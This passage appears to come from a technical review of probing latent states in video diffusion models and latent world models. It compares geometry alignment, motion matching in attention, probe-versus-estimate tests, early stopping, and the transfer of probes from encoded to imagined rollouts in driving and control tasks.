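| DFoT aligned with DINOv2 (REPA) | 297 | 0.3337 | 315 |
| VideoREPA | 455 | 0.3823 | 190 |
| DFoT given rendered geometry as input | 280 | 0.3792 | 297 |
| Geometry Forcing with VGGT | 243 | 0.3337 | 272 |
| Geometry Forcing with Pi3 | 309 | 0.3171 | 303 |

Geometry Forcing with VGGT improves on DFoT in all three columns. But aligning DFoT with DINOv2, an encoder for single images, lowers the reprojection error by exactly as much, so the gain on that measure doesn't depend on a 3D teacher. VideoREPA, which aligns the generator with relations between another model's features, has the best revisit error in the table but the worst reprojection error, so the two consistency measures rank the methods differently.

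Neither measure compares the video with a true scene. A reconstruction can fit a generated room well even if the room's proportions are impossible, because the reprojection error only measures how consistent the video is with itself. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave Geometry Forcing 4.44 for keeping objects consistent and DFoT 2.73, a clearer difference than the automatic measures show. VGGT also learned mostly from static scenes, so it suits house tours better than videos with moving objects.

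The choice of layer mattered for alignment, as it does for probing. Aligning the third of DFoT's seven layers gave the best long videos. Wu and colleagues report that aligning the last three layers worked less well, but all six published scores for that version are identical to those for rendered geometry, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Matching points between frames

Depth describes one frame at a time, while motion requires a model to match points across frames. In a video diffusion transformer, attention compares a query vector from one patch with a key vector from another. According to *DA-Flow* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the DiffTrack study found that in selected layers these comparisons match corresponding points in different frames.

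Min and colleagues tested the idea in an image-restoration model that had no mechanism for comparing frames. They extended its attention across several frames and trained it further to restore three-frame clips, without motion labels. To estimate motion, they compared each patch's query in one frame with every patch's key in the next, turned the similarities into weights with a softmax, and used those weights to average the patch positions.

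Suppose a patch at position 3 has similarities of 0, 3 and 1 with positions 3, 4 and 5 in the next frame. The softmax weights are 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11, and the weighted average position is 4.07. The patch has moved about 1.07 positions, or 17 pixels if each patch is 16 pixels wide. The method has no parameters to train, so a good result can't come from a probe that learned the task itself.

The reference motion came from SEA-RAFT, a standard estimator, run on the undamaged frames. The extra training lowered the error in nearly every layer and made it stable across denoising steps. Without this training, the error depended strongly on the step. The best layers also changed, from 10, 12, 16 and 17 to 3, 13, 16 and 17, so a layer that works well in one version of a model may not work well in another.

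Min and colleagues next built a motion estimator on these latent states and tested it on artificially damaged videos. The table gives the average error in pixels. The last two rows are means over ten denoising steps, and both use the RAFT estimator as their starting point.

| Estimator | Sintel | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT alone | 10.69 | 3.94 |
| With latent states before the extra training | 7.51 | 2.25 |
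| With latent states after the extra training | 6.91 | 2.21 |

Most of the improvement was available before the model had trained on any video. Some of it may come from training the estimator on damaged videos, although RAFT trained on the same data had a larger error on Sintel than the full system.

Min and colleagues also tried a restoration model designed for video, and its latent states matched points much less accurately than either version of their own model. They attribute this to the video model compressing several frames into one. Wan 2.1's autoencoder similarly compresses 97 frames into 25 time slices. A probe for motion between neighbouring frames may fail on such models because the frames no longer have separate latent states.

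### Probes against the model's own estimate

Some studies of video diffusion models conclude that the latent states contain physical information that the input or output lacks. Ghorbani points out a flaw in this inference. The estimate x̂ comes from the latent states and the noisy input, so it can't contain information about the outcome that they lack. A probe on the latent states can therefore beat a simple readout of the estimate only because the information is easier to extract from them.

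Ghorbani's test asks how much a layer adds to the estimate when equally flexible readouts, tuned in the same way, have access to each:

gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate)

The experiments used generators of human motion because they output joint positions, from which balance, flight and the rate of falling can be calculated. The main model, MDM, produced motions for 250 text prompts, and a second set of 245 prompts described jumps and similar movements. No prompt appeared in both training and test data. The table gives results for the 50-step version of MDM, a fifth of the way through denoising. Flight is scored by AUC, and balance and the rate of falling by R².

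| Property of the final motion | Calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout, estimate | Tuned readout, layer | Tuned readout, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance while moving | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| In flight or not | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Rate of falling, jump prompts | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

With tuned readouts, the layers add information only about the rate of falling, where including the layer raises R² by 0.077. The first two columns of scores also suggest a gain for balance and flight, but it disappears with tuning. The gain for the rate of falling drops to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and below 0.02 by 60%, as the score from the estimate alone rises. In a second generator, MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025 and did not hold in every repeat of the analysis.

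A gain of zero could also mean the test isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Ghorbani added a weak artificial signal about balance to the layer, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 in a linear readout. The same procedure detected it, with a gain of 0.013.

The ranking also depended on the number of training prompts. With 25 prompts, the balance calculated directly from the estimate scored 0.783, the tuned readout of the estimate scored 0.757, and the tuned readout of the layer scored 0.617. With 50 prompts, the tuned readout of the estimate scored highest.

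The depth results for Wan 2.1 haven't passed this test. Hong and colleagues compared their linear probe with two existing depth models run on the decoded estimate at 10% of the steps. The depth models scored 11.64 and 5.17, against 15.52 for the probe, but they had not been trained on blurred images like these, while the probe had been trained on this task. Even for colour, the result depends on the measure. The linear probe beat the decoded estimate until about 14% of the steps by PSNR, but by LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, it had fallen behind by the 8% point. Training a depth readout on x̂ would show whether the layers add anything.

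Ghorbani also re-examined one result for video. Parsa Esmati and colleagues had reported in 2026 that linear probes on Wan's latent states could separate possible from impossible videos, while a probe on the clean compressed video was at chance. They concluded that the transformer constructs the information. Ghorbani tested the compressed videos of 360 clips from IntPhys, the benchmark of simulated scenes used with V-JEPA, by comparing possible and impossible versions of the same scene:

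| Linear readout of | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 52.1% |
| Time slices on a 4 × 4 grid | 54.4% |
| Absolute change between slices on a 4 × 4 grid | 77.9% |
| Both grid inputs | 79.6% |

The compressed video already contained the information, but a weighted sum could recover it only after Ghorbani took absolute values. The transformer may still add something useful. Ghorbani's readout judged single videos correctly only 62% of the time, compared with the 81% that Esmati and colleagues reported for the transformer's latent states, although the 81% also averages in a second benchmark.

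### Stopping bad videos early

If a probe can predict after a few denoising steps that a video will be implausible, the system can skip the remaining computation. Ghorbani describes a 2026 study by Chujun Tang, Lei Zhong and Fangqiang Ding that uses probes on denoising features to discard implausible videos early, and compares this with methods such as random selection and picking the best of several finished videos.

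Ghorbani's own experiment measured how much such a method can save in human-motion generation. The most common failure was floating, in which the body hangs above the ground without falling. It occurred in about 9% of samples from the 50-step MDM. A simple rule that needs no training stopped any sample whose estimate already showed floating at 20% of the steps. Of the samples it stopped, 80% would have floated, and it caught 59% of all floating samples.

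The savings were small because finishing every sample, checking the result and trying again if it fails already takes little computation. Compared with that method, the rule saved 3.4% to 6.7% of the computation for the same quality, and trained probes on the layers did about as well. A perfect detector would have saved 6.7% to 14.9%.

Early stopping saves more compute for a generator that often produces implausible videos. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of failing, the system allows two tries, and an attempt stopped early uses a fifth of the compute of a full one. Without early stopping, the system runs 1.1 attempts on average. A perfect detector would save four fifths of the 0.1 wasted attempts, which is 0.08 out of 1.1, or 7%. If half of all samples failed, it would save 0.4 out of 1.5, or 27%.

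A user can also decide to abandon an unwanted video after 10% of the steps, because the decoders of Hong and colleagues produce a preview of a four-second video in about half a second. In a test with 35 people, participants said these previews predicted the final content better than the decoded estimate in 74.6% of comparisons. The previews also came with depth and surface maps, which the estimate didn't include, so this result doesn't show that the colour preview alone was better.

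## Probes fitted on real observations and applied to imagined futures

Planners choose actions using imagined states, but researchers usually fit and test their probes on states encoded from real observations. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an obstacle probe on the encoded states of a driving model and applied it, unchanged, at every step of a rollout. The probe's accuracy fell steadily, and the experiment can't fully separate the causes.

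### An obstacle probe in a driving simulator

Kwon and colleagues trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step the model receives a small colour image and four numbers, including the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. Its latent state has 256 entries in h and 64 in z.

The planner searches much as PlaNet's does, with 500 action sequences of 12 to 15 steps, and favours sequences whose predicted states resemble those of expert driving. It also gives a bonus to sequences on which five extra prediction networks disagree, because disagreement is a common measure of a model's uncertainty.

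The obstacle probe is an MLP with one hidden layer that outputs a logit, a number that rises with the estimated probability of an obstacle. The probe's loss was added to the world model's and the two were trained together, so the probe could shape the latent states as well as read them. Its scores therefore don't show how well an RSSM trained without the probe represents obstacles.

The test had four steps:

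1. Collect 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without one.
2. Encode each sequence and record the probe's logit at the frame where the car encounters the obstacle.
3. Starting from that encoded state, predict 15 steps ahead with the prior, using the agent's own planned actions.
4. Apply the same probe at each step.

In the table, separation is the mean logit for sequences with an obstacle minus the mean logit for clear ones.

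| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The separation fell by 57% over the 15 steps, and almost half of that fall came in the first step. Separation would also fall if every logit moved closer to the average, but the AUC wouldn't change. If the logits of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUCs correspond to group means 1.47 standard deviations apart at first and 0.77 after 15 steps, a fall of 48%. Most of the change therefore reflects greater overlap between the groups.

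With 100 sequences in each group, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04. Comparisons between depths are more reliable than these errors suggest, because the same sequences appear at every depth. However, all the results come from one trained model, and Kwon and colleagues present them as a single-seed case study.

The driving results are harder to connect to the probe. When the planner received the obstacles' true coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes. Without the coordinates, it avoided none of nine. But Kwon and colleagues removed six mechanisms at once, including a steering reflex and a set of ready-made manoeuvres, so the planner might have failed to find a lane change even with perfect information about the obstacle.

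They also tested whether disagreement among the five networks could warn the planner. Disagreement distinguished sequences with obstacles from those without at close to chance, with an AUC of 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after 15. They conclude that the planner has no sign that it has lost the obstacle, but the test only shows that disagreement was no higher when there was an obstacle. A useful warning would have to be higher when the prediction is wrong, so disagreement has to be compared with prediction error.

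### Three explanations for the drop

The imagined state may no longer encode the obstacle. If one step of a rollout drops information, later steps can't recover it, because the model receives no new images.

The model may also have predicted the wrong future. The imagined state then does describe an obstacle or an empty road, but not what the planned actions would lead to, so the probe gives the wrong answer even though it reads the state correctly.

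The third possibility is that the information has moved to a part of the state that the probe doesn't use. For example, a probe that learned to find the obstacle in z may miss it when only h still represents it.

The first imagined step helps separate these explanations, because h is the same h the encoder would use for the next real frame and only z differs. The drop in AUC from 0.851 to 0.788 therefore comes from replacing the encoded z with a predicted one, apart from any change in the scene during that step. The obstacle may still be fully present in h, which probably carries Dreamer's long-term memory in the Memory Maze. A probe on h alone would test this.

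Kwon and colleagues argue that the model loses the signal. They reason that a fixed difference between encoded and imagined states would lower the AUC once and then leave it constant, but the AUC kept falling. However, the imagined states could become less and less like those the probe was trained on, because by the tenth step h depends on nine predicted values of z. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain some of the decline and propose refitting the probe on imagined states as the next test.

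A correct prediction could also lower the score, because the labels describe the sequence at the moment of the encounter and stay the same afterwards. If the model takes one step per frame, 15 steps last 0.75 seconds, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 15 m in that time. Some obstacles could be beside or behind the car by then, and a perfect model would stop representing them as ahead. To check this, a researcher would need to know what the camera would have shown.

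### How to separate the explanations

Three scores at each depth k would separate most of these cases:

- E, the original probe's score on the encoded state of the true future frame
- T, the original probe's score on the imagined state
- F, the score of a new probe of the same type, fitted on imagined states at depth k and tested on other sequences

The total drop then splits into two parts:

E − T = (F − T) + (E − F)

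F − T measures information that the imagined state still contains but the original probe can't recover. E − F measures information that even a new probe can't recover. For the driving model, only T is available after the first frame. The encoded score of 0.851 comes from the start of the rollout, so the total drop at step 15, E − T, is unknown.

Calculating E requires knowing where the imagined actions would have led. In CARLA, one could run the planned actions in the simulator from the same starting point and encode the resulting images. *StarWM* (2026) describes a simpler method for an environment with known rules. The model predicts 15 steps from each encoded state under random actions, and a program computes the correct labels (an object's colour, shape, size and position) from the starting labels and those actions. *ATM* (2026) also fits separate probes on true and predicted transitions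 and tests each probe on both kinds. Its probes decode the action that connects two latent states, but the same design would work for objects.

Suppose the obstacle should end up at −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres from the centre of the lane in four sequences, where negative numbers are to the left. The encoder would represent these futures as (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the original probe outputs the first entry, so E is 1. The table shows four ways the prediction could go wrong. The new probe is tested on the cases it was fitted on to keep the arithmetic short.

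| What happened | Imagined states | T (R²) | F (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle was lost | (0, 0) in all four | 0 | 0 |
| Its predicted positions are unrelated to the truth | (1, 0), (−3, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Every predicted position is 2 m too far right | (−1, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Its position moved to the second entry | (0, −3), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |

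The original probe gives the same score when the obstacle is lost and when its position moves to the second entry. The new probe separates these two cases, but it doesn't separate a lost obstacle from random positions. The original probe's readings do, because they are all 0 when the obstacle is lost and as widely spread as the true positions when the positions are random.

The new probe can also score perfectly when the prediction is wrong. If every imagined obstacle is 2 m too far right, the new probe learns to subtract 2, but a planner that uses the imagined state would still steer in the wrong place. The shifted states look like ordinary encoded states, with 0 in the second entry, while the states in the last row don't resemble any encoded state. A researcher can measure this difference by calculating the distance from each imagined state to the nearest encoded one, as Singh did for the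 latent states of unfamiliar test images.

Another risk of refitting is that if the agent chooses the actions and steers differently when there is an obstacle, the new probe may detect the steering rather than the obstacle. A probe that receives only the actions would show how much of the score comes from the steering.

Information can also be spread over several latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave one of their probes of the image-trained version of LeWorldModel three successive latent states, concatenated, because that model represents the scene over a short window of frames rather than in a single state. A probe that reads one imagined state at a time would miss a velocity that shows only in how the states change.

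The comparison with encoded states also shows which problems the rollout didn't cause. For example, the rotation of the T-shaped block was blurred in the decoded predictions of Hegde and colleagues, but it was also blurred when they decoded the three frames that the model had observed. The encoder or the decoder must therefore have lost the detail.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measured prediction error and the networks' disagreement together. They used two versions of the RSSM on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot, and trained each version five times per task. A decoder trained together with the model turned latent states into body positions. They also ran each rollout's actions in the simulator to find out what the body would really have done.

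They selected starting states with the lowest and highest disagreement among five prediction networks, to represent familiar and unfamiliar situations, and let the model predict 50 steps. The position error grew in both groups. Disagreement stayed low for familiar starting states. For unfamiliar ones, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were getting worse. Disagreement therefore gave some information about the next step but not about the error accumulated over the rollout. This more direct test supports the conclusion that Kwon and colleagues drew for the driving model.

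Berger and colleagues attribute the result to rollouts drifting towards familiar states. When they projected the latent states onto two dimensions, rollouts from unusual starting points moved towards the paths that the model followed most often. By contrast, a model that predicts the body's physical state directly became unstable from such starting points, and its networks gave very different predictions. The researchers don't consider the projections conclusive, because two dimensions show only part of a latent state.

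If the explanation is right, a probe can give a wrong reading that looks plausible. Suppose the cheetah would fall on its back, but the imagined state drifts to that of a normal run. The probe then outputs a normal running pose. If falls and normal runs end in the same imagined state, even a refitted probe can't distinguish them.

The model's reward predictor shows a similar bias. Like a probe, it trains on encoded states, and the agent then uses it in rollouts. Its predictions were accurate one step after an encoded state but systematically too high over longer rollouts, perhaps because the familiar states tend to come from successful behaviour.

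Berger and colleagues trained the decoder on encoded states and didn't refit it on imagined ones, so it may cause some of the position errors. If the rollouts do return to familiar states, the decoder should still work there, but the low disagreement is itself part of the evidence that those states are familiar.

### Task heads that worked on predicted features

Transfer from real to predicted states can work much better than in the driving model. *DINO-Foresight* (Karypidis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer to predict the features that a frozen DINOv2 encoder would compute for a future street scene, given the features of four earlier frames. It also trained task heads, small networks that turn features into a map of object classes, depths or surface directions. Heads trained on the features of real images can be applied to the predicted features without retraining.

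For comparison, they applied the heads to the features of the true future frame, which corresponds to E, and to those of the last observed frame, as if nothing had moved. The class score in the table is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The depth and surface scores are the percentage of pixels close enough to the reference.

| Task | Time ahead | Last frame reused | Predicted features | True future features |
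|---|---|---|---|---|
| All object classes | 0.18 s | 54.7 | 71.8 | 77.0 |
| All object classes | 0.54 s | 40.4 | 59.8 | 77.0 |
| Movable objects | 0.18 s | 52.0 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| Movable objects | 0.54 s | 32.3 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| Depth | 0.18 s | 84.1 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Depth | 0.54 s | 77.8 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Surface direction | 0.18 s | 89.2 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| Surface direction | 0.54 s | 84.0 | 91.3 | 95.3 |

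At 0.18 seconds ahead, the predicted features close 77% of the gap in object-class scores between reusing the last frame and using the true future frame, and 90% of the gap in depth scores. At 0.54 seconds, they close 53% and 67%. Without the reused-frame baseline, the depth scores would look more impressive than they are, because most of a street's depth map hardly changes in half a second. Scores fall most for movable objects, whose future positions a driver most needs to predict.

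Several differences from the driving model could explain why the heads kept working. The predictor is trained directly to match the features that the heads read, and those features don't change during training because the encoder is frozen. Each patch also keeps its own feature vector, so a small car doesn't have to share one vector with the rest of the scene. The predictions also cover short times, although the 15 steps in CARLA may not last much longer.

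The result depends on both the features and the predictor. When Karypidis and colleagues replaced DINOv2 features with the compressed images of a VAE, the heads scored 33.4 for object classes on features predicted 0.18 seconds ahead, worse than the 37.1 from reusing the last frame. With DINOv2 features, the heads scored 48.3 on high-resolution frames 0.54 seconds ahead when the predictor had trained only on low-resolution frames, and 59.8 when it had also trained briefly at high resolution. The heads scored 77.0 on true future features in both cases, so the entire difference came from the predictor.

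They also fine-tuned VISTA, a driving model with 2.5 billion parameters, to generate future frames, and then encoded those frames with DINOv2. On these encoded frames, the heads scored 64.9 and 53.9 for object classes, compared with 71.8 and 59.8 on predicted features. Errors in a generated image may lower a readout's accuracy even when the image looks convincing.

### Readouts that trained on predicted states

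Some results that look like successful transfer come from readouts that had already been trained on predicted states. For example, *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) adds a second planner to a frozen LeWorldModel. This planner predicts waypoints, which are latent states several steps ahead that the original planner then tries to reach. To show what the waypoints contain, the paper trains a decoder to turn them back into images. The decoder's mean squared error was 0.0040 on encoded waypoints and 0.0097 on predicted ones, and its structural similarity (1 for identical images) was 0.991 and 0.983.

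These scores show that the predicted waypoints retain most of the visible scene. They don't show that a decoder fitted only on encoded waypoints would transfer, because this decoder was also trained on predicted waypoints, at half the weight. In the terms used above, the comparison is closer to E against F, and T is missing. Structural similarity is also a lenient measure for PushT, since most of the image is plain background.

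Their planning experiments show why the choice of actions matters. The first predicted waypoint had an error of 0.081 relative to the true one with the recorded actions, and 0.347 with the actions the planner chose. The second waypoint's error was only 0.011, because the planner had searched for actions that would bring it close to the goal. Part of the 0.347 may reflect a different but valid route. However, the waypoints decoded from the planner's search were diffuse, and the agent often failed to reach a sensible position when aiming for them.

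For goals 50 steps away, the agent succeeded in 73.3% of episodes when it received true future states as waypoints, and in 38.7% when it received the planner's own waypoints. Restricting the search to actions similar to recorded ones made the decoded waypoints sharper and raised success to 48.7%. Testing a probe only on rollouts with recorded actions can therefore miss the errors that occur when a planner searches for actions that score well under the model. The driving study avoided this problem by using the agent's planned actions.

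Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, fitted their decoders entirely on predicted states. Their robot navigation model predicts four latent states, 0.4 to 1.6 seconds ahead, before it chooses a path. After training, they froze the model and fitted decoders for depth, object classes and occupancy (which cells of a 3D grid are filled). They fitted new decoders of the same kind for each representation they compared.

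| Decoder input | Depth error | Occupancy overlap | Object-class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real future frame, encoded by the model | 0.075 | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Predicted latent state | 0.091 | 34.8% | 23.4% |
| Predicted state, model trained without the prediction loss | 0.107 | 31.4% | 18.5% |
| Real future frame, DINOv3 features averaged into one vector | 0.152 | 25.9% | 16.8% |

Decoders recover nearly the same information from the predicted state as from the model's encoding of the real future frame. In the notation above, E and F are close. But each score comes from its own decoder, so the comparison doesn't show whether a decoder fitted on real frames would also work on predicted states.

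The third row is the important control, where the latent states still reached an occupancy overlap of 31.4% without any loss on the predictions. Much of the score therefore comes from what the robot could already see, since the scene is mostly unchanged 0.4 seconds later. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their predicted state beats pretrained encoders given the real future frame, but the comparison is unfavourable to those encoders because averaging their features into one vector discards much of the layout that the decoders have to recover.

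### Training the decoder on rollouts

If a decoder fails on imagined states because it has only seen encoded ones, the obvious solution is to train it on rollouts. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, isolated this change. From an encoded state, their model predicts K steps without further observations, and a new loss term compares every decoded prediction with the true observation:

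L = (1/K) Σₖ ‖D(ẑₜ₊ₖ) − uₜ₊ₖ‖²

D is the decoder, ẑ is an imagined state, and u is the true observation. PlaNet's designers had considered a loss of this kind but judged it too computationally demanding for images.

The test system was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves, sampled at 64 points. Forecasts were scored by how long their error stayed below a fixed threshold. With the same number of parameters, forecasts lasted 3.87 time units (about 39 steps) with the standard losses and 6.97 (about 70 steps) with the rollout loss. The rollout loss did better in all ten planned comparisons. A separate decoder for imagined states did worse than a shared one in seven of the ten, so the improvement didn't come from additional parameters.

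The rollout loss trains the encoder and the predictor as well as the decoder. Shah and Shrestha measured the distance between each imagined state and the encoded state of the true future, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two unrelated moments. After 3.9 time units, the distance was 0.39 with the standard losses and 0.33 with the rollout loss. At a distance of 0.3, the decoded error was 0.38 with the standard losses and 0.28 with the rollout loss. This suggests that the predictions improved and that the decoder also coped better with errors in them, but the measurements don't show how much each contributed.

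They interpret the growing distance as evidence that imagined states leave the range of encoded states, but the distance could also grow because the imagined states are ordinary states for the wrong moment, as in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues describe. In a chaotic system, the distance would approach 1 even for an almost perfect model, because tiny errors grow until the forecast is unrelated to the true state.

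The benefit may also be specific to this kind of system. A model that predicts the 64 values directly, without a latent state, lasted 7.00 time units when it trained on its own rollouts. In preliminary results on two control tasks, the rollout loss did better, but most of its advantage disappeared when both versions trained for the same number of steps. If the future is genuinely random, a decoder trained with squared error on rollouts will tend towards the average of the possible outcomes, much like early depth readings from a video diffusion model.

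Training with a rollout loss can improve a model, but researchers can't use it to measure an existing one because it changes what the latent states contain. To test an existing model, they have to freeze it and fit a new probe on its rollouts.

### Adding the probe to the training loss

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained a recurrent world model on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The model receives 180 distance measurements from the bird instead of an image. In addition to predicting the next observation, it had to let a linear probe read the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from its recurrent state:

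total loss = prediction loss + λ × (probe's mean squared error)

Increasing λ to 64 lowered the prediction loss on both training and test data about as much as doubling the size of the network. The probe loss also made unlabeled features of the game easier to decode. Linear probes recovered these features better from a trained model than from an untrained network only when training included the probe loss.

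To test rollouts, Zahorodnii stopped giving the model observations from the game at a chosen moment and fed its own predictions back as input. Errors grew more slowly in the models trained with the probe loss when the bird was between pairs of pipes, but not while it was passing through a pair, perhaps because the game is much less predictable there. These errors measure how well the model predicted its next observation, not whether the probe could still read the bird's height during the rollout.

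The driving model already had a loss of this kind because it trained jointly with its obstacle probe, but the obstacle signal still faded. Both studies applied the probe loss only to states computed with real observations, so neither model was trained directly to keep the labelled quantity readable in a rollout. Researchers could also apply the probe loss at each imagined step, as Shah and Shrestha did with their decoder, but this requires correct labels for those steps. The recording supplies the labels for recorded actions, while for actions chosen by a planner, the researcher has to run the simulator.
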